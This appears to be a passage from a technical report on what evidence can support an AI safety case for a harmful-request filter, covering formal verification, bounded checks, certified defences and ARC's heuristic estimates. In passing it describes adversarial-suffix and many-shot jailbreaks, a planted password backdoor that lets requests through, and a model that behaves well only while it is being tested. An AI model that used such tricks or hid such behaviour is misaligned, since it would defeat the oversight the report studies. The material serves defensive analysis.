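Unlike a counterexample, a "verified" answer normally comes with nothing that others can check, but verifiers could produce a proof with each one. A proof for the tiny network above would list the cases *x* ≤ 0 and *x* ≥ 0, show that they cover the whole range, and give the arithmetic showing that the output is at most 1 in each. A separate program could check this proof without searching for a good way to split the problem. As with Lean's kernel, a bug in the verifier could not cause a false result to be accepted as long as the small checker was correct.

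Proof-producing verifiers exist, but *SoundnessBench* notes that each works only with a specific underlying verifier, so they can't check the results of most other tools. The proofs can also be long, because they must cover every part the verifier split the problem into. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs of "verified" answers as a longer-term goal for the competition. Until then, a false "verified" goes unpenalized unless a competing tool refutes it. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic also doesn't guarantee that the result holds for the network as implemented.

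Some researchers therefore verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) introduces 912 verification problems written in plain C, with the rounding included, and uses them to test eight general-purpose software verifiers. This approach is much closer to what a safety case needs, but the largest network in these problems has about 170,000 parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). The largest in VNN-COMP has 138 million, about 800 times as many.

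A less demanding measure is outward rounding, where the verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up so that its own rounding errors can't make a bound too tight. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026), which certifies networks that read text one word at a time, used outward rounding to recheck some of its results for two types of network. It tested every bound against sampled inputs but did not recheck its other results with outward rounding. A reviewer who saw only the word "certified" could not tell which results had been rechecked. Outward rounding also doesn't protect against errors that arise when the deployed network adds its numbers in a different order.

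The company can deal with the order of addition by keeping the computing environment fixed. Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds hold for the deployed network if the computer always adds in one known order and the verifier uses the same order, precision and rounding. The company would then have to verify the filter again whenever it changed the hardware, the software library or even the number of requests it processes at once. The filter would also lose some speed, since GPUs are fast partly because they do many additions in parallel without a fixed order. If the order is unknown, the verifier has to allow for the worst possible order, and Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers with a set number of decimal or binary places, because its rounding errors have a known limit.

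A large model would be slow to run in a fixed environment. The company's classifier is small, so it may run quickly enough on a single processor that adds everything in order. This is probably the best repair for this filter as well as the easiest.

### How large a language model can verifiers handle?

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is one of the largest language models that researchers have certified in 2026. It has 124 million parameters, and the largest current models have thousands of times as many. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) presents a method for proving that GPT-2 will still choose the same next word after tiny changes to the numbers that represent the text. With changes of up to 0.002, the method succeeded on 20 of 50 samples.

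That figure was originally 54%. The method multiplies an error allowance by a safety factor, and some of the certificates were wrong when the factor was 1.5. Raising it to 2.0 removed every known failure in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. This is a sensible precaution, but if the researchers chose the factor because it passed their tests, the guarantee depends on those tests. A safety case should describe such a certificate as a well-tested estimate, even if the paper describes it as verification.

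Other researchers work on pieces of a model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) bounds the output of one attention head along one direction. Attention heads are the parts of a language model that combine information from different words, and the smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 of them. NeuralSAT's developers have proposed ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) borrows techniques for training large models across many processors.

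Vision transformers were hard to verify in VNN-COMP, even though their designers had cut them down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters to make verification feasible. The networks classify only about 60% of images correctly. No tool except ACT could verify more than 123 of the 200 properties, but α,β-CROWN verified all 18 properties of the image classifier with 138 million parameters. Size alone is therefore a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify, because the network's design and the range of inputs can matter more.

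Text creates another difficulty because a sentence changes by whole letters or words, while an image can change by a tiny amount. Replacing one word may move the numbers that represent it by much more than 0.002. Checking every possible text is infeasible, since a model like GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (words and pieces of words), which gives about 10⁴⁷ different texts of ten tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a sound verifier that can only observe a model's answers may have to try every text in the set being verified, and concludes that practical verification needs a set with structure the verifier can exploit, such as all texts that match a pattern.

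Nobody can yet use these methods to prove that a current chatbot never gives out a poison recipe. They are much better suited to a small classifier in front of the chatbot.

### What a verified bound would show about the filter

VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark already includes classifiers similar to the company's filter. It is based on *NLP Verification* (2024), in which Marco Casadio and colleagues set out a general method for verifying text classifiers. One of the benchmark's two networks deals with medical questions to chatbots, and the other detects when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's creators suggest that verified classifiers like these could screen requests before they reach a larger model.

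To apply the method to the filter, the company would start with one harmful request and produce many versions of it by adding typing errors, swapping words and rephrasing whole sentences with a language model. A separate network would turn each version into 30 numbers, which define a point in 30-dimensional space. The company would then find the smallest box that contains all of these points and use a verifier to check whether the classifier blocks every point in the box.

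The classifiers in safeNLP have only about 4,000 parameters, so the best tools can settle every case. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck verified 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. This is a poor result for classifiers specially trained to resist such changes. But most points in a box don't correspond to any sentence, so a counterexample may be a set of 30 numbers that no user could produce by typing. The 662 refutations therefore don't mean that 662 harmful sentences would get through.

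A "verified" answer covers every point in the box, including versions of the request that nobody has written yet, which no amount of testing could establish. But the box contains only the versions the company thought of and whatever lies between them, so a user might phrase the request in a way that falls outside it. The company could make the box larger, but the classifier would then be more likely to fail somewhere inside it.

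The company can at least measure this gap. Suppose it asks people who have not seen the original versions to write 2,000 new ones, and 1,900 of those versions fall inside the box. If the verdict is right, the classifier blocks all 1,900, and the company can concentrate its testing on the kinds of wording in the other 100. It can't conclude that the classifier will catch 95% of attempts once it is deployed, because blocked users will keep rewording their requests.

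The proof also starts from the 30 numbers, so it doesn't cover the network that produces them. If the company updates that network, the same sentences may produce different numbers, and the old box will no longer be relevant. The safety case should name the exact version of both networks, the verifier, the number format and the margin the verifier proved.

With those details, a fixed environment, and agreement between two separately written verifiers, a reviewer could reasonably treat the claim about the box as close to settled. The claim that fewer than 1 in 10,000 harmful requests get through needs evidence about all the other requests people will send and how many of them fall inside any box the company has checked.

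## Bounded checks and analyses that are unsound by design

A verifier that proves a property for one box of inputs leaves the rest of the problem open. Engineers often accept the same limitation with ordinary software because a full proof would take too long. Some of their tools check every case up to a limit, while others examine a whole program but ignore the programming language features that are hardest to analyse. Either kind of result can be good evidence in a safety case if the case claims only what the tool checked.

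### Unrolling a loop

Bounded model checking searches every execution of a program up to a chosen number of loop repetitions. Suppose the company's filter splits each request into *n* chunks and stores the classifier's score for each one:

```
scores = room for 4 numbers
i = 0
while i < n:
    scores[i] = classify(chunk[i])
    i = i + 1
```

The four slots are numbered 0 to 3. If a request has five chunks, the program writes the fifth score past the last slot, overwriting whatever is in memory there, which might be the decision to block.

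An engineer first picks a bound *k*, say 4. The checker replaces the loop with four copies of its body, each of which runs only if the loop would have got that far. It then translates the result into a logical formula and adds the opposite of the property. The property is that every write lands in slots 0 to 3, so the opposite is that some write lands in slot 4 or higher:

(*n* > 0 and 0 ≥ 4) or (*n* > 1 and 1 ≥ 4) or (*n* > 2 and 2 ≥ 4) or (*n* > 3 and 3 ≥ 4)

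Finally, a program called a solver looks for a value of *n* that makes the formula true. There is none, since 0, 1, 2 and 3 are all below 4, so the code passes. With *k* = 5, the formula gains "or (*n* > 4 and 4 ≥ 4)", and the solver returns *n* = 5, a counterexample that the engineer can run. (Solvers can have bugs too, just as proof kernels can.)

The checker can also test whether the loop could continue after the last copy, which would mean the bound was too low. For *k* = 4, it tests whether *n* can be more than 4. If nothing limits the length of a request, the solver finds *n* = 5, and the checker reports that the bound was too low. If earlier code rejects every request with more than four chunks, the solver finds no such *n*. The four copies then cover every possible execution, so the bounded result is a full proof for this program. In CBMC, a bounded checker for C, this test is called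 an unwinding assertion. Without this test, the checker ignores longer executions, and the engineer sees the same "pass" whether or not any exist.

Some loops have no limit, such as one that serves requests until the machine shuts down. An engineer can try to verify these by induction, showing that the property holds at the start and that each iteration preserves it. This covers any number of iterations, but the engineer may have to find a stronger property first, because assuming the original one before an iteration is often not enough to prove it afterwards.

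### What Anthropic and Theorem proved

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a company that builds verification tools, in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. They started with OSS-Fuzz, Google's collection of small test programs that feed arbitrary data to a library and check for crashes. A fuzzer normally runs these programs on huge numbers of inputs. Anthropic and Theorem instead turned each test's expected result into a theorem about every input up to a size limit.

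The theorems cover 239 of these test programs, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Each states that the compiled program will exit normally, without a crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion, on any input under 64 MB. Claude wrote deductive proofs rather than unrolling loops, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The proofs total about 180 million lines, with roughly 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

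The number of different inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so no amount of testing could have shown the same thing. The limit hardly matters for a library that reads fonts, but it does for one that reads videos or disk images, because ordinary files of those types often exceed it.

The proofs also assume a RISC-V processor, a single thread, a fixed amount of memory, a Linux system that behaves as the model describes, and a program with all its library code built into one file. OpenNET lists threads, dynamic linking (loading library code when the program starts) and hardware faults among the risks left out. Claude patched some of the libraries before proving anything about them, so those proofs do not cover the unpatched versions.

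*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) repeats Anthropic and Theorem's own caveat that these libraries usually run on an x86 or ARM processor with glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The proofs were for RISC-V and used musl, a much simpler C library. Musl's string comparison function compiles to 14 instructions on RISC-V, while the version that glibc selected on Leip's x86 machine has 316.

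Leip's team at the security company Zellic, working with V12, has since proved a security property of one x86 program linked with glibc, from launch to exit. This closes part of the gap, but the theorem covers only one specific processor and assumes that the program's memory requests always succeed and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The theorem also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up.

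### Analysers that skip the hard parts

A feature called reflection lets Java programs load code whose name is supplied as text while the program is running. An analyser that runs beforehand can't determine the name. Smaragdakis tells students that if the analyser assumes any code might load, the result is too imprecise to use. He also warns that treating such features with full caution can leave more than half of a program beyond analysis.

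Most tool makers therefore ignore reflection, or handle only its common uses. *In Defense of Soundiness* (Livshits, Sridharan and colleagues, 2015), a manifesto that Smaragdakis also signed, introduced the term "soundy" for analyses like these, which cover most of a language soundly and deliberately leave out a few known features. The manifesto accepts soundy tools because full soundness would make them too slow or too imprecise, and because many uses, such as finding bugs, don't require a tool to cover every behaviour.

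Its signatories object when researchers don't discuss what their analyses leave out. They describe soundness in practice as "an engineering choice", yet say that most researchers outside a small group of experts don't realise how common unsoundness is. They ask anyone who publishes a soundy analysis to explain the general implications of its omissions and assess how much they matter for the programs analysed. They also want shared guidelines, perhaps one set per language, on which features a tool should handle.

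Such a disclosure lets a safety case treat a soundy result much like a bounded one. Suppose an analyser ignores reflection and reports that no request can bypass the filter. The company can claim that no request bypasses the filter in any execution without reflection, and show separately that the deployed program never uses reflection. This second step serves the same purpose as the unwinding assertion. It has to cover every library the program loads, and those libraries are where it is most likely to fail.

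Where a program does use the skipped features, developers can at least measure how often the tool's assumptions fail. *An Experimental Evaluation of Deliberate Unsoundness in a Static Program Analyzer* (Christakis, Müller and Wüstholz, 2015) reports such measurements for Clousot, an analyser for Microsoft's .NET languages. The researchers added run-time checks of Clousot's unsound assumptions to six open-source projects. Clousot had analysed only a third of the methods (named blocks of code) soundly. Real executions broke its assumptions in 2% to 26% of the rest, depending on the project, but Clousot didn't miss any errors as a result.

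This is encouraging for someone looking for bugs in non-malicious code, but it is weaker evidence about a system under attack, because an attacker can look for the one execution in which a broken assumption matters.

### Certified against twenty extra tokens

Attackers can sometimes get a harmful request past a safety filter by adding a string of nonsense to it. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence with a guarantee, called erase-and-check. For a limit of 20 tokens, it runs the filter on the prompt as received, then with the last token erased, then the last two, and so on up to 20. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these 21 versions.

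The guarantee holds because, if an attacker adds at most 20 tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the versions checked is the original request. If the filter would flag that request by itself, no suffix within the limit can prevent detection. The proof assumes only that the filter always gives the same result for the same text, not that it is reliable.

With the language model Llama 2 as the filter, the method was certain to catch 92% of the harmful test prompts, whatever suffix of up to 20 tokens an attacker added. The 92% is a measurement of how often Llama 2 recognised harmful prompts, and the proof shows that such a suffix can't lower it. Other safety cases could separate what is proved from what is measured just as clearly.

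The number of checks grows quickly as the filter covers more kinds of addition. For a 100-token prompt, covering one inserted block of up to 20 tokens anywhere requires 1,811 checks, and covering just three extra tokens scattered anywhere requires 166,751. Each check can also wrongly flag a harmless prompt. If the filter wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless texts and its errors are independent, 21 checks would block about 2% of harmless prompts and 1,811 checks would block 84%. Errors on nearly identical texts are not independent, so the real figures should be lower, but Kumar and colleagues found that accuracy on safe prompts fell as they raised the limit, especially with Llama 2.

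They later added faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts, either a random sample or the ones that look most promising, and these lack the guarantee. None of the more recent certificates for GPT-2 and for networks that read one word at a time covers a user who asks a large chatbot for the same poison in different words.

### Do most bugs show up on small inputs?

People who rely on bounded checks usually defend them with Daniel Jackson's small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most bugs have a small counterexample, so checking all small cases will find most bugs. There is decent evidence for this in ordinary software. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan and colleagues (2014) studied 198 user-reported failures in five distributed systems and found that 98% could be reproduced with three machines or fewer. In *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without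 Proof?* (1996), Tony Hoare starts from the related puzzle that software mostly works even though testers have tried only a tiny fraction of the paths through it.

However, "small" can refer to different quantities. The overflow in Lean's runtime needed only a 156-byte file but an enormous length, so checking every file up to 200 bytes would have covered it, but checking every length up to a million would not. Verdi's stack overflow needed few servers but a huge backlog of requests. A safety case that relies on the hypothesis should specify which quantity was small.

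A bigger problem is that the hypothesis concerns all bugs, whereas a safety case depends on the bugs left after testing. OSS-Fuzz had tested the 123 libraries for years, and Claude still found hundreds of bugs in them. *Claude da Anthropic gera 180 milhões de linhas de prova* (Rockweew, 2026) reports that many of these bugs appear only under very specific conditions, such as an enormous input file or a particular sequence of accesses. We should expect this, since years of testing will have removed most of the bugs that are easy to trigger.

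Bayes' rule shows how much difference it makes. Suppose a reviewer starts from even odds that a program has no bugs, and thinks that 9 in 10 buggy programs would fail within the bound. A clean result then has an *f* of 0.1 and raises confidence to 91%. If earlier testing has already caught the easy bugs, perhaps only 3 in 10 of the remaining buggy programs would fail within the bound. A clean result would then raise confidence from 50% to only 59%.

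The hypothesis is much less plausible for neural networks. A loop runs the same instructions on its third item and its three-thousandth, so a program that handles three items correctly will usually handle more until it reaches some limit. In a language model, each added word can change how the model responds to all the others. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with invented dialogues in which an assistant answers harmful questions. The model did not answer a harmful question after five dialogues, but it consistently did after 256. An exhaustive check of short prompts could have passed and missed this failure.

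The models in that experiment are old, and a small classifier may behave differently. But nobody has shown that neural network failures tend to have short counterexamples, so a safety case shouldn't rely on that assumption.

### Narrowing the claim to fit the check

A bounded check is sound evidence for a bounded claim. The safety case should therefore state the limit in the claim, as in "no crash on any input under 64 MB", and argue separately that the limit doesn't matter in deployment. Even someone who rejects all unsound evidence can accept the bounded claim. The doubt is then about whether the limit matters, and because the safety case states that claim explicitly, reviewers can raise defeaters against it.

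Developers can narrow any claim until some tool can prove it. A safety case could then contain dozens of proved statements that cover almost nothing users do. Reviewers can guard against this by asking what share of real use each claim covers and what evidence there is about the rest.

Developers can sometimes test the link directly. In the same project, Claude wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that it matched a formal description of CPython, the standard interpreter. To test the description itself, the team ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both interpreters. OpenNET reports that the results matched in 99.95% of cases and that the roughly 850 differences came from known edge cases.

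Enforcing the limit is an even better link. For the code that stores the filter's scores, the company could reject any request with more than four chunks before it reaches the loop. The bounded check would then cover every request the loop can receive, but people who paste in long documents would get an error message.

This won't work for the classifier. At 10,000 requests a second, checking every request of up to three words from a list of 1,000 would take 28 hours. Four words would take more than three years, and five words more than 3,000. Real requests are longer than that, and limiting users to three words would make the chatbot useless. The test could still find failures to fix, but a clean result would be very little evidence of how the classifier behaves in deployment. Testing random samples of longer requests would provide better evidence, though it wouldn't cover every case.

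Erase-and-check would be more useful. By running the classifier 21 times per request, the company could claim that if the classifier blocks a request without a suffix, adding one of up to 20 tokens won't get it past the filter. This would stop one common type of automated attack. It wouldn't help with harmful requests that the classifier misses without any suffix, and the company's claim allows fewer than 1 in 10,000 of those. An attacker who knows the limit could also use a longer suffix, which the certificate doesn't cover.

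## Statistical and heuristic estimates

When the company can't prove that its filter has a property, it can still estimate how likely the property is to fail. Some methods, including randomised smoothing and conformal prediction, come with a stated error rate that a reviewer can use as the *f* in Bayes' rule, although the error rates of these two methods mean very different things. Other methods give a reasoned figure with no indication of how wrong it might be. The best-known are the heuristic arguments developed by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group.

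### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier into a new one that decides by vote. The new classifier makes many copies of an input with random noise added, runs the original classifier on each and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input can't overturn a large majority, because the noisy copies of the changed input mostly overlap with those of the original. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved exactly how large a change the vote can withstand for Gaussian noise.

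Suppose the company starts with the 30 numbers that represent one known harmful request. It makes 1,000 copies, adds noise with a standard deviation σ of 0.5 to every number, and finds that the classifier blocks all 1,000. Let *p* be the true probability that the classifier blocks a noisy copy. The chance that it blocks all 1,000 copies is *p*¹⁰⁰⁰, which is 0.001 when *p* is 0.9931 and smaller when *p* is lower. The company can therefore be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.9931.

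The next step converts this probability into a distance. Let Φ(*z*) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. If an attacker moves the request by a distance *r*, the probability of "block" can't fall below Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − *r*/σ). "Block" keeps its majority as long as that figure is above one half, which is true whenever

*r* < σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*) = 0.5 × 2.46 ≈ 1.23

The certificate covers every change shorter than 1.23, including one an attacker has chosen carefully. The 99.9% confidence accounts only for randomness in the noise. For any classifier, the procedure has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of issuing a false certificate, so *f* is at most 0.001. Few other kinds of evidence have an error rate this well founded. This limit applies to each certificate separately, so a company that certifies 5,000 requests could get about five false certificates. Rerunning the procedure with fresh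 noise until it gives the desired result would also raise the error rate.

The proof treats the classifier as a black box, so it works for networks that are too large for bound propagation. Cohen and colleagues certified that an image classifier's answers on 49% of ImageNet photographs would stay correct under any change to the image with a Euclidean length below 0.5. No other certified defence had worked on ImageNet at the time.

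The certificate applies to the vote, so the company has to deploy the vote and run the classifier many times per request. It should also leave a margin below the certified radius of 1.23, because an attacker who moves a request by almost that much could bring the probability of "block" down to nearly one half, where a vote among 1,000 copies is close to a coin toss. At a distance of 1.0, the probability is still at least 68%, and a vote of that size will almost never be wrong. Using 100,000 copies instead of 1,000 would extend the certified radius only to about 1.9.

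A certificate shows that the answer stays the same within a region, which is useful only if the answer was right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to certify regions where a classifier is always wrong. The usual form of smoothing also certifies only round regions, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022), but rewordings of a request may spread much further in some directions than in others.

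### Conformal prediction

The verifier NNV gets its probabilistic guarantees from conformal prediction. In Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, NNV's developers say this method handles large networks better than their other methods do.

In the simplest version, the company draws 999 random points from a box of inputs and records the margin by which "block" wins at each. If it drew one more point in the same way, each of the 1,000 points would be equally likely to have the smallest margin, so the chance that the new one does is 1 in 1,000. If the smallest recorded margin is 0.3, the new point's margin will be at least 0.3 with probability 99.9%. Papers write this probability as 1 − α, with α = 0.001. The calculation requires no knowledge of the network.

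This probability covers the random draw of all 1,000 points, including the new one, so it doesn't mean that the company can be 99.9% confident that the whole box is safe. Suppose the classifier fails in one millionth of the box. The 999 points will all miss that region about 99.9% of the time, so if someone reads the result as "every point in the box is safe", *f* is about 0.999. Even for random inputs, the 0.1% is an average over possible sets of 999 points. There is about a 5% chance that more than 0.3% of the box has smaller margins than any the company recorded. More careful versions of the method state both figures.

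The guarantee depends on the new point coming from the same process as the others, an assumption statisticians call exchangeability. The assumption fails if an attacker chooses the point, if the company tunes the classifier on the 999 points, or if users start to write differently. A reviewer who sees "99.9%" on both a smoothing certificate and a conformal one should therefore ask whether an attacker can choose the input. The smoothing certificate covers any input the attacker chooses within the radius, but the conformal guarantee does not cover chosen inputs.

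### The presumption of independence

Sampling is little help with failures so rare that the samples probably won't include any. ARC wants to estimate the probability of such failures from the network's inner workings. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) starts with a rule that mathematicians already use informally. If we know the probabilities of A and B but nothing about how they are related, we multiply them to estimate the probability of both. If we later find a connection, we revise the estimate.

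For example, suppose a circuit has three inputs, *a*, *b* and *c*, each independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. It has two AND gates, each of which outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. Gate 1 takes *a* and *b*, and gate 2 takes gate 1's output and *c*. Multiplying the input probabilities gives gate 1 a 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 chance of outputting 1, and gate 2 a 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance. The result for gate 2 is correct because only one of the eight possible input combinations makes it output 1.

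If gate 2 is connected to *a* instead of *c*, multiplying still gives 1/8, but the true probability is 1/4 because the two gates share an input. A further argument corrects the estimate. Gate 1 can output 1 only if *a* is 1, so whenever gate 2's first input is 1, its second must be too, and the calculation becomes 1/4 × 1 = 1/4.

The same mistake could easily appear in the filter's safety case. Suppose the company runs two checks on each request, and each misses 1 in 100 harmful ones. Under the presumption of independence, the combined failure rate is 1 in 10,000, the highest rate the company's claim allows. If both checks miss the same requests, the real rate is 1 in 100.

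Christiano and colleagues want a program, called a heuristic estimator, that takes a question and any set of arguments and returns a best guess. They list properties it should have, such as never contradicting a proof it has been given, and say they know of no estimator with all of them. Their candidate, cumulant propagation, tracks averages, correlations and more complicated relationships through a calculation, and treats any relationship it hasn't tracked as zero. This can produce impossible answers, such as an estimate of −1.2 for the average of a squared number in one of their examples.

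### One-sided arguments

Unlike a valid proof, a valid heuristic argument can take a reviewer further from the truth. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a sum A + B + C, where each term is either +1 or −1. With no other information, the best guess is 0. If someone proves that A is +1, the best guess rises to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the new guess is further from it than the old one.

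With more terms, someone can do this deliberately. Suppose a risk score is the sum of 100 such terms, half of them +1 and half −1, so the true score is 0. A developer who wants the risk to look low proves the values of the 50 negative terms and stops. The estimator counts the other 50 as zero, so it returns −50, although every argument it received was correct. An honest developer who looks for reasons the estimate is too high, and stops once it drops below the target, will produce the same bias.

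Inviting a critic to add opposing arguments would help, and so would recording every argument the developers considered. But Christiano and colleagues expect that anyone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find some.

### Tests on rare outputs

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested several methods for estimating how often a language model would choose a particular token as its next one when given random text. They used small models with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as Python code and Spanish words. They picked tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, measured by running each model on about 4.3 billion random texts. Each method then had roughly 65,000 runs to estimate these probabilities, too few for most of the tokens to appear even once in ordinary sampling.

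Two of the methods use importance sampling. They search for texts that make the model choose the token, sample heavily from similar texts, and then correct for the oversampling. A third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), relies on the presumption of independence. It records the model's internal state for about 65,000 texts and splits each state into two uncorrelated parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial states, and counts how many would produce the token.

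The table gives the results for the four-layer model. A perfect estimate has a loss of 0, one that is ten times too high has a loss of 1.4, and one that is ten times too low has a loss of 6.7. The last column converts each average loss into the constant overestimate that would produce it.

| Method | Average loss | Equivalent overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, changing one token at a time | 1.48 | 11 times |
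| Importance sampling, treating each position separately | 1.92 | 18 times |
| QLD | 2.16 | 23 times |
| Bell curve fitted to the token's scores | 2.48 | 32 times |
| Best single guess for all tokens | 2.62 | 36 times |

Ordinary sampling almost always returns zero here, so the methods were compared with the best single guess instead. Every method beat that guess, but none was accurate. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They concluded that its independence assumption was at fault, since uncorrelated quantities can still be dependent.

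These scores also make all the methods look better than they would in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer facing an unknown risk would not have those probabilities. Parulekar and Liu repeated the test without this adjustment in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026). The importance sampling methods often found no text that produced the rarest tokens and returned an estimate of zero, which would look like perfect safety in a safety case. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

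Parulekar and Liu also tried their own method, which estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of likelier steps. A one-in-a-million event, for example, could be split into about 20 steps, each with a 50% chance of happening once the previous one has. Its estimates centred closer to the truth than QLD's but were more scattered, and some were far too low.

Which method did better depended on the scoring. When the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method did better than QLD on two of the three models and tied on the other. When it penalized underestimates much more, QLD did better because it tends to overestimate. That bias is useful in a safety case, where underestimates are the dangerous error, but it isn't guaranteed to hold on a different network.

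### Estimates without any samples

In May 2026 ARC reported a clearer success on a much easier kind of network. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses cumulant propagation to estimate a network's average output from its weights alone. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions of the method beat sampling by a factor of roughly 10 to 100 on the same computing budget.

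The new method did especially well on rare events. With compute equivalent to 5,695 samples, its typical error was under 30% for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000. With the same compute, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method outperformed every alternative tested until the events were nearly as rare as 1 in 57 million.

However, these networks had random weights and had not been trained, so their neurons had no learned relationships for the method to miss. The most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling on networks with eight hidden layers. Wu and colleagues describe trained networks and networks designed by an adversary as open problems. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have since started a public contest to improve the estimates, again on random networks.

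### Compact proofs

Researchers can also use a network's structure without giving up the guarantee. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They found that each network attends more to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to most. They used this explanation to prove lower bounds on the networks' accuracy without running every possible input.

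| Proof | Calculations needed | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | About 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check the network's main parts separately | About 34 million | 95.3% |
| Rely further on the explanation | About 2 million | 70.2% |

The proofs that take less compute are weaker because they leave parts of the network unexplained. Each unexplained part adds a small error that looks like noise, and a proof has to cover the case where all the errors combine in the worst possible way. Gross and colleagues warn that bounds can quickly become worthless as these errors accumulate. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method mainly for judging explanations, since a more faithful explanation allows a tighter bound. Even the 95.3% proof would do little to support the company's claim about the filter, because it allows a failure rate 470 times the claimed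 one.

A heuristic estimate would assume instead that the unexplained errors mostly cancel out. This assumption is probably close to the truth for an ordinary network, and the estimate could give useful figures where a proof gives none. But the assumption fails if training, or a person, has arranged the errors so that they add up. Much of the disagreement about heuristic estimates is over whether developers can rule out such an arrangement.

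### Should a safety case accept heuristic estimates?

Supporters mainly argue that no other method can assess the rarest failures. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data. Finding an input that produces a particular output is infeasible by sampling or searching, but treating the output as random immediately gives the probability of that result. They also worry about a model that behaves well until it notices some sign that testing is over. Testers might never produce that sign, but analyzing the weights could in principle reveal what the model would do.

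*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, one researcher's account of the Alignment Research Center's (ARC) plan, describes the aim as never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles behaviour already seen. ARC hopes to find structure as it forms during training, use it to better estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and then train the model to lower that estimate.

Paul Christiano, who recently returned to lead ARC, sees this research as a backup in case current safety methods stop working. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. This is a reasonable case for funding the research, but it also implies that safety cases are unlikely to rely on the results soon.

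Heuristic estimates have had few successes so far, and those involve single tokens from small models or untrained networks. Christiano notes that nobody can analyse how GPT-5.6 works to predict how often it will solve simple maths problems, although running it gives the answer at once. A commenter on *A Bird's Eye View of ARC's Research* complained that no results justified basing the whole agenda on heuristic arguments. The 2026 work on random networks only partly answers this complaint.

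Adversarial networks are a harder problem. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does when it runs. If someone scrambled a network's weights like this, analysing them would be hopeless. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes watching the training, before anything is hidden, but a company that downloads a finished classifier can't do that. ARC's researchers also admit that they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate.

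An accurate estimate of the failure rate can also miss a deliberate backdoor. Suppose someone has secretly trained the filter to let through any request that begins with a ten-token password. Random text would begin with the password only about once in 10⁴⁷ requests. An estimator could estimate this rate exactly, and the safety case would report a negligible failure rate, but whoever planted the password would get through every time. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating, over a very broad range of inputs, the probability of behaviour so extreme that it could never happen by accident. Even a tiny probability would then be a warning. This would help only if the estimator were accurate for probabilities too small to check by experiment.

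### Calibrating the estimates

Developers could learn how wrong these methods tend to be by testing them on failures common enough to count directly. They would have to record each estimate before counting the failures, and publish all the results. If they did this for 300 varied failures and no estimate was more than ten times too low, they could be 95% confident that such underestimates happen in fewer than 1% of similar cases. This bound would give reviewers the value for *f* that they currently lack.

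Similarity is hard to establish because the failures that matter most are too rare to count, and Parulekar and Liu found that QLD's errors grew as events became rarer. Developers should therefore check whether accuracy declines with rarity across the range they can measure and, if it does, use wider margins beyond that range. They could also plant rare failures of known probability in test networks and ask a separate team to estimate them, much as SoundnessBench plants hidden counterexamples to test verifiers, but the result would apply only to networks whose flaws resemble the planted ones.

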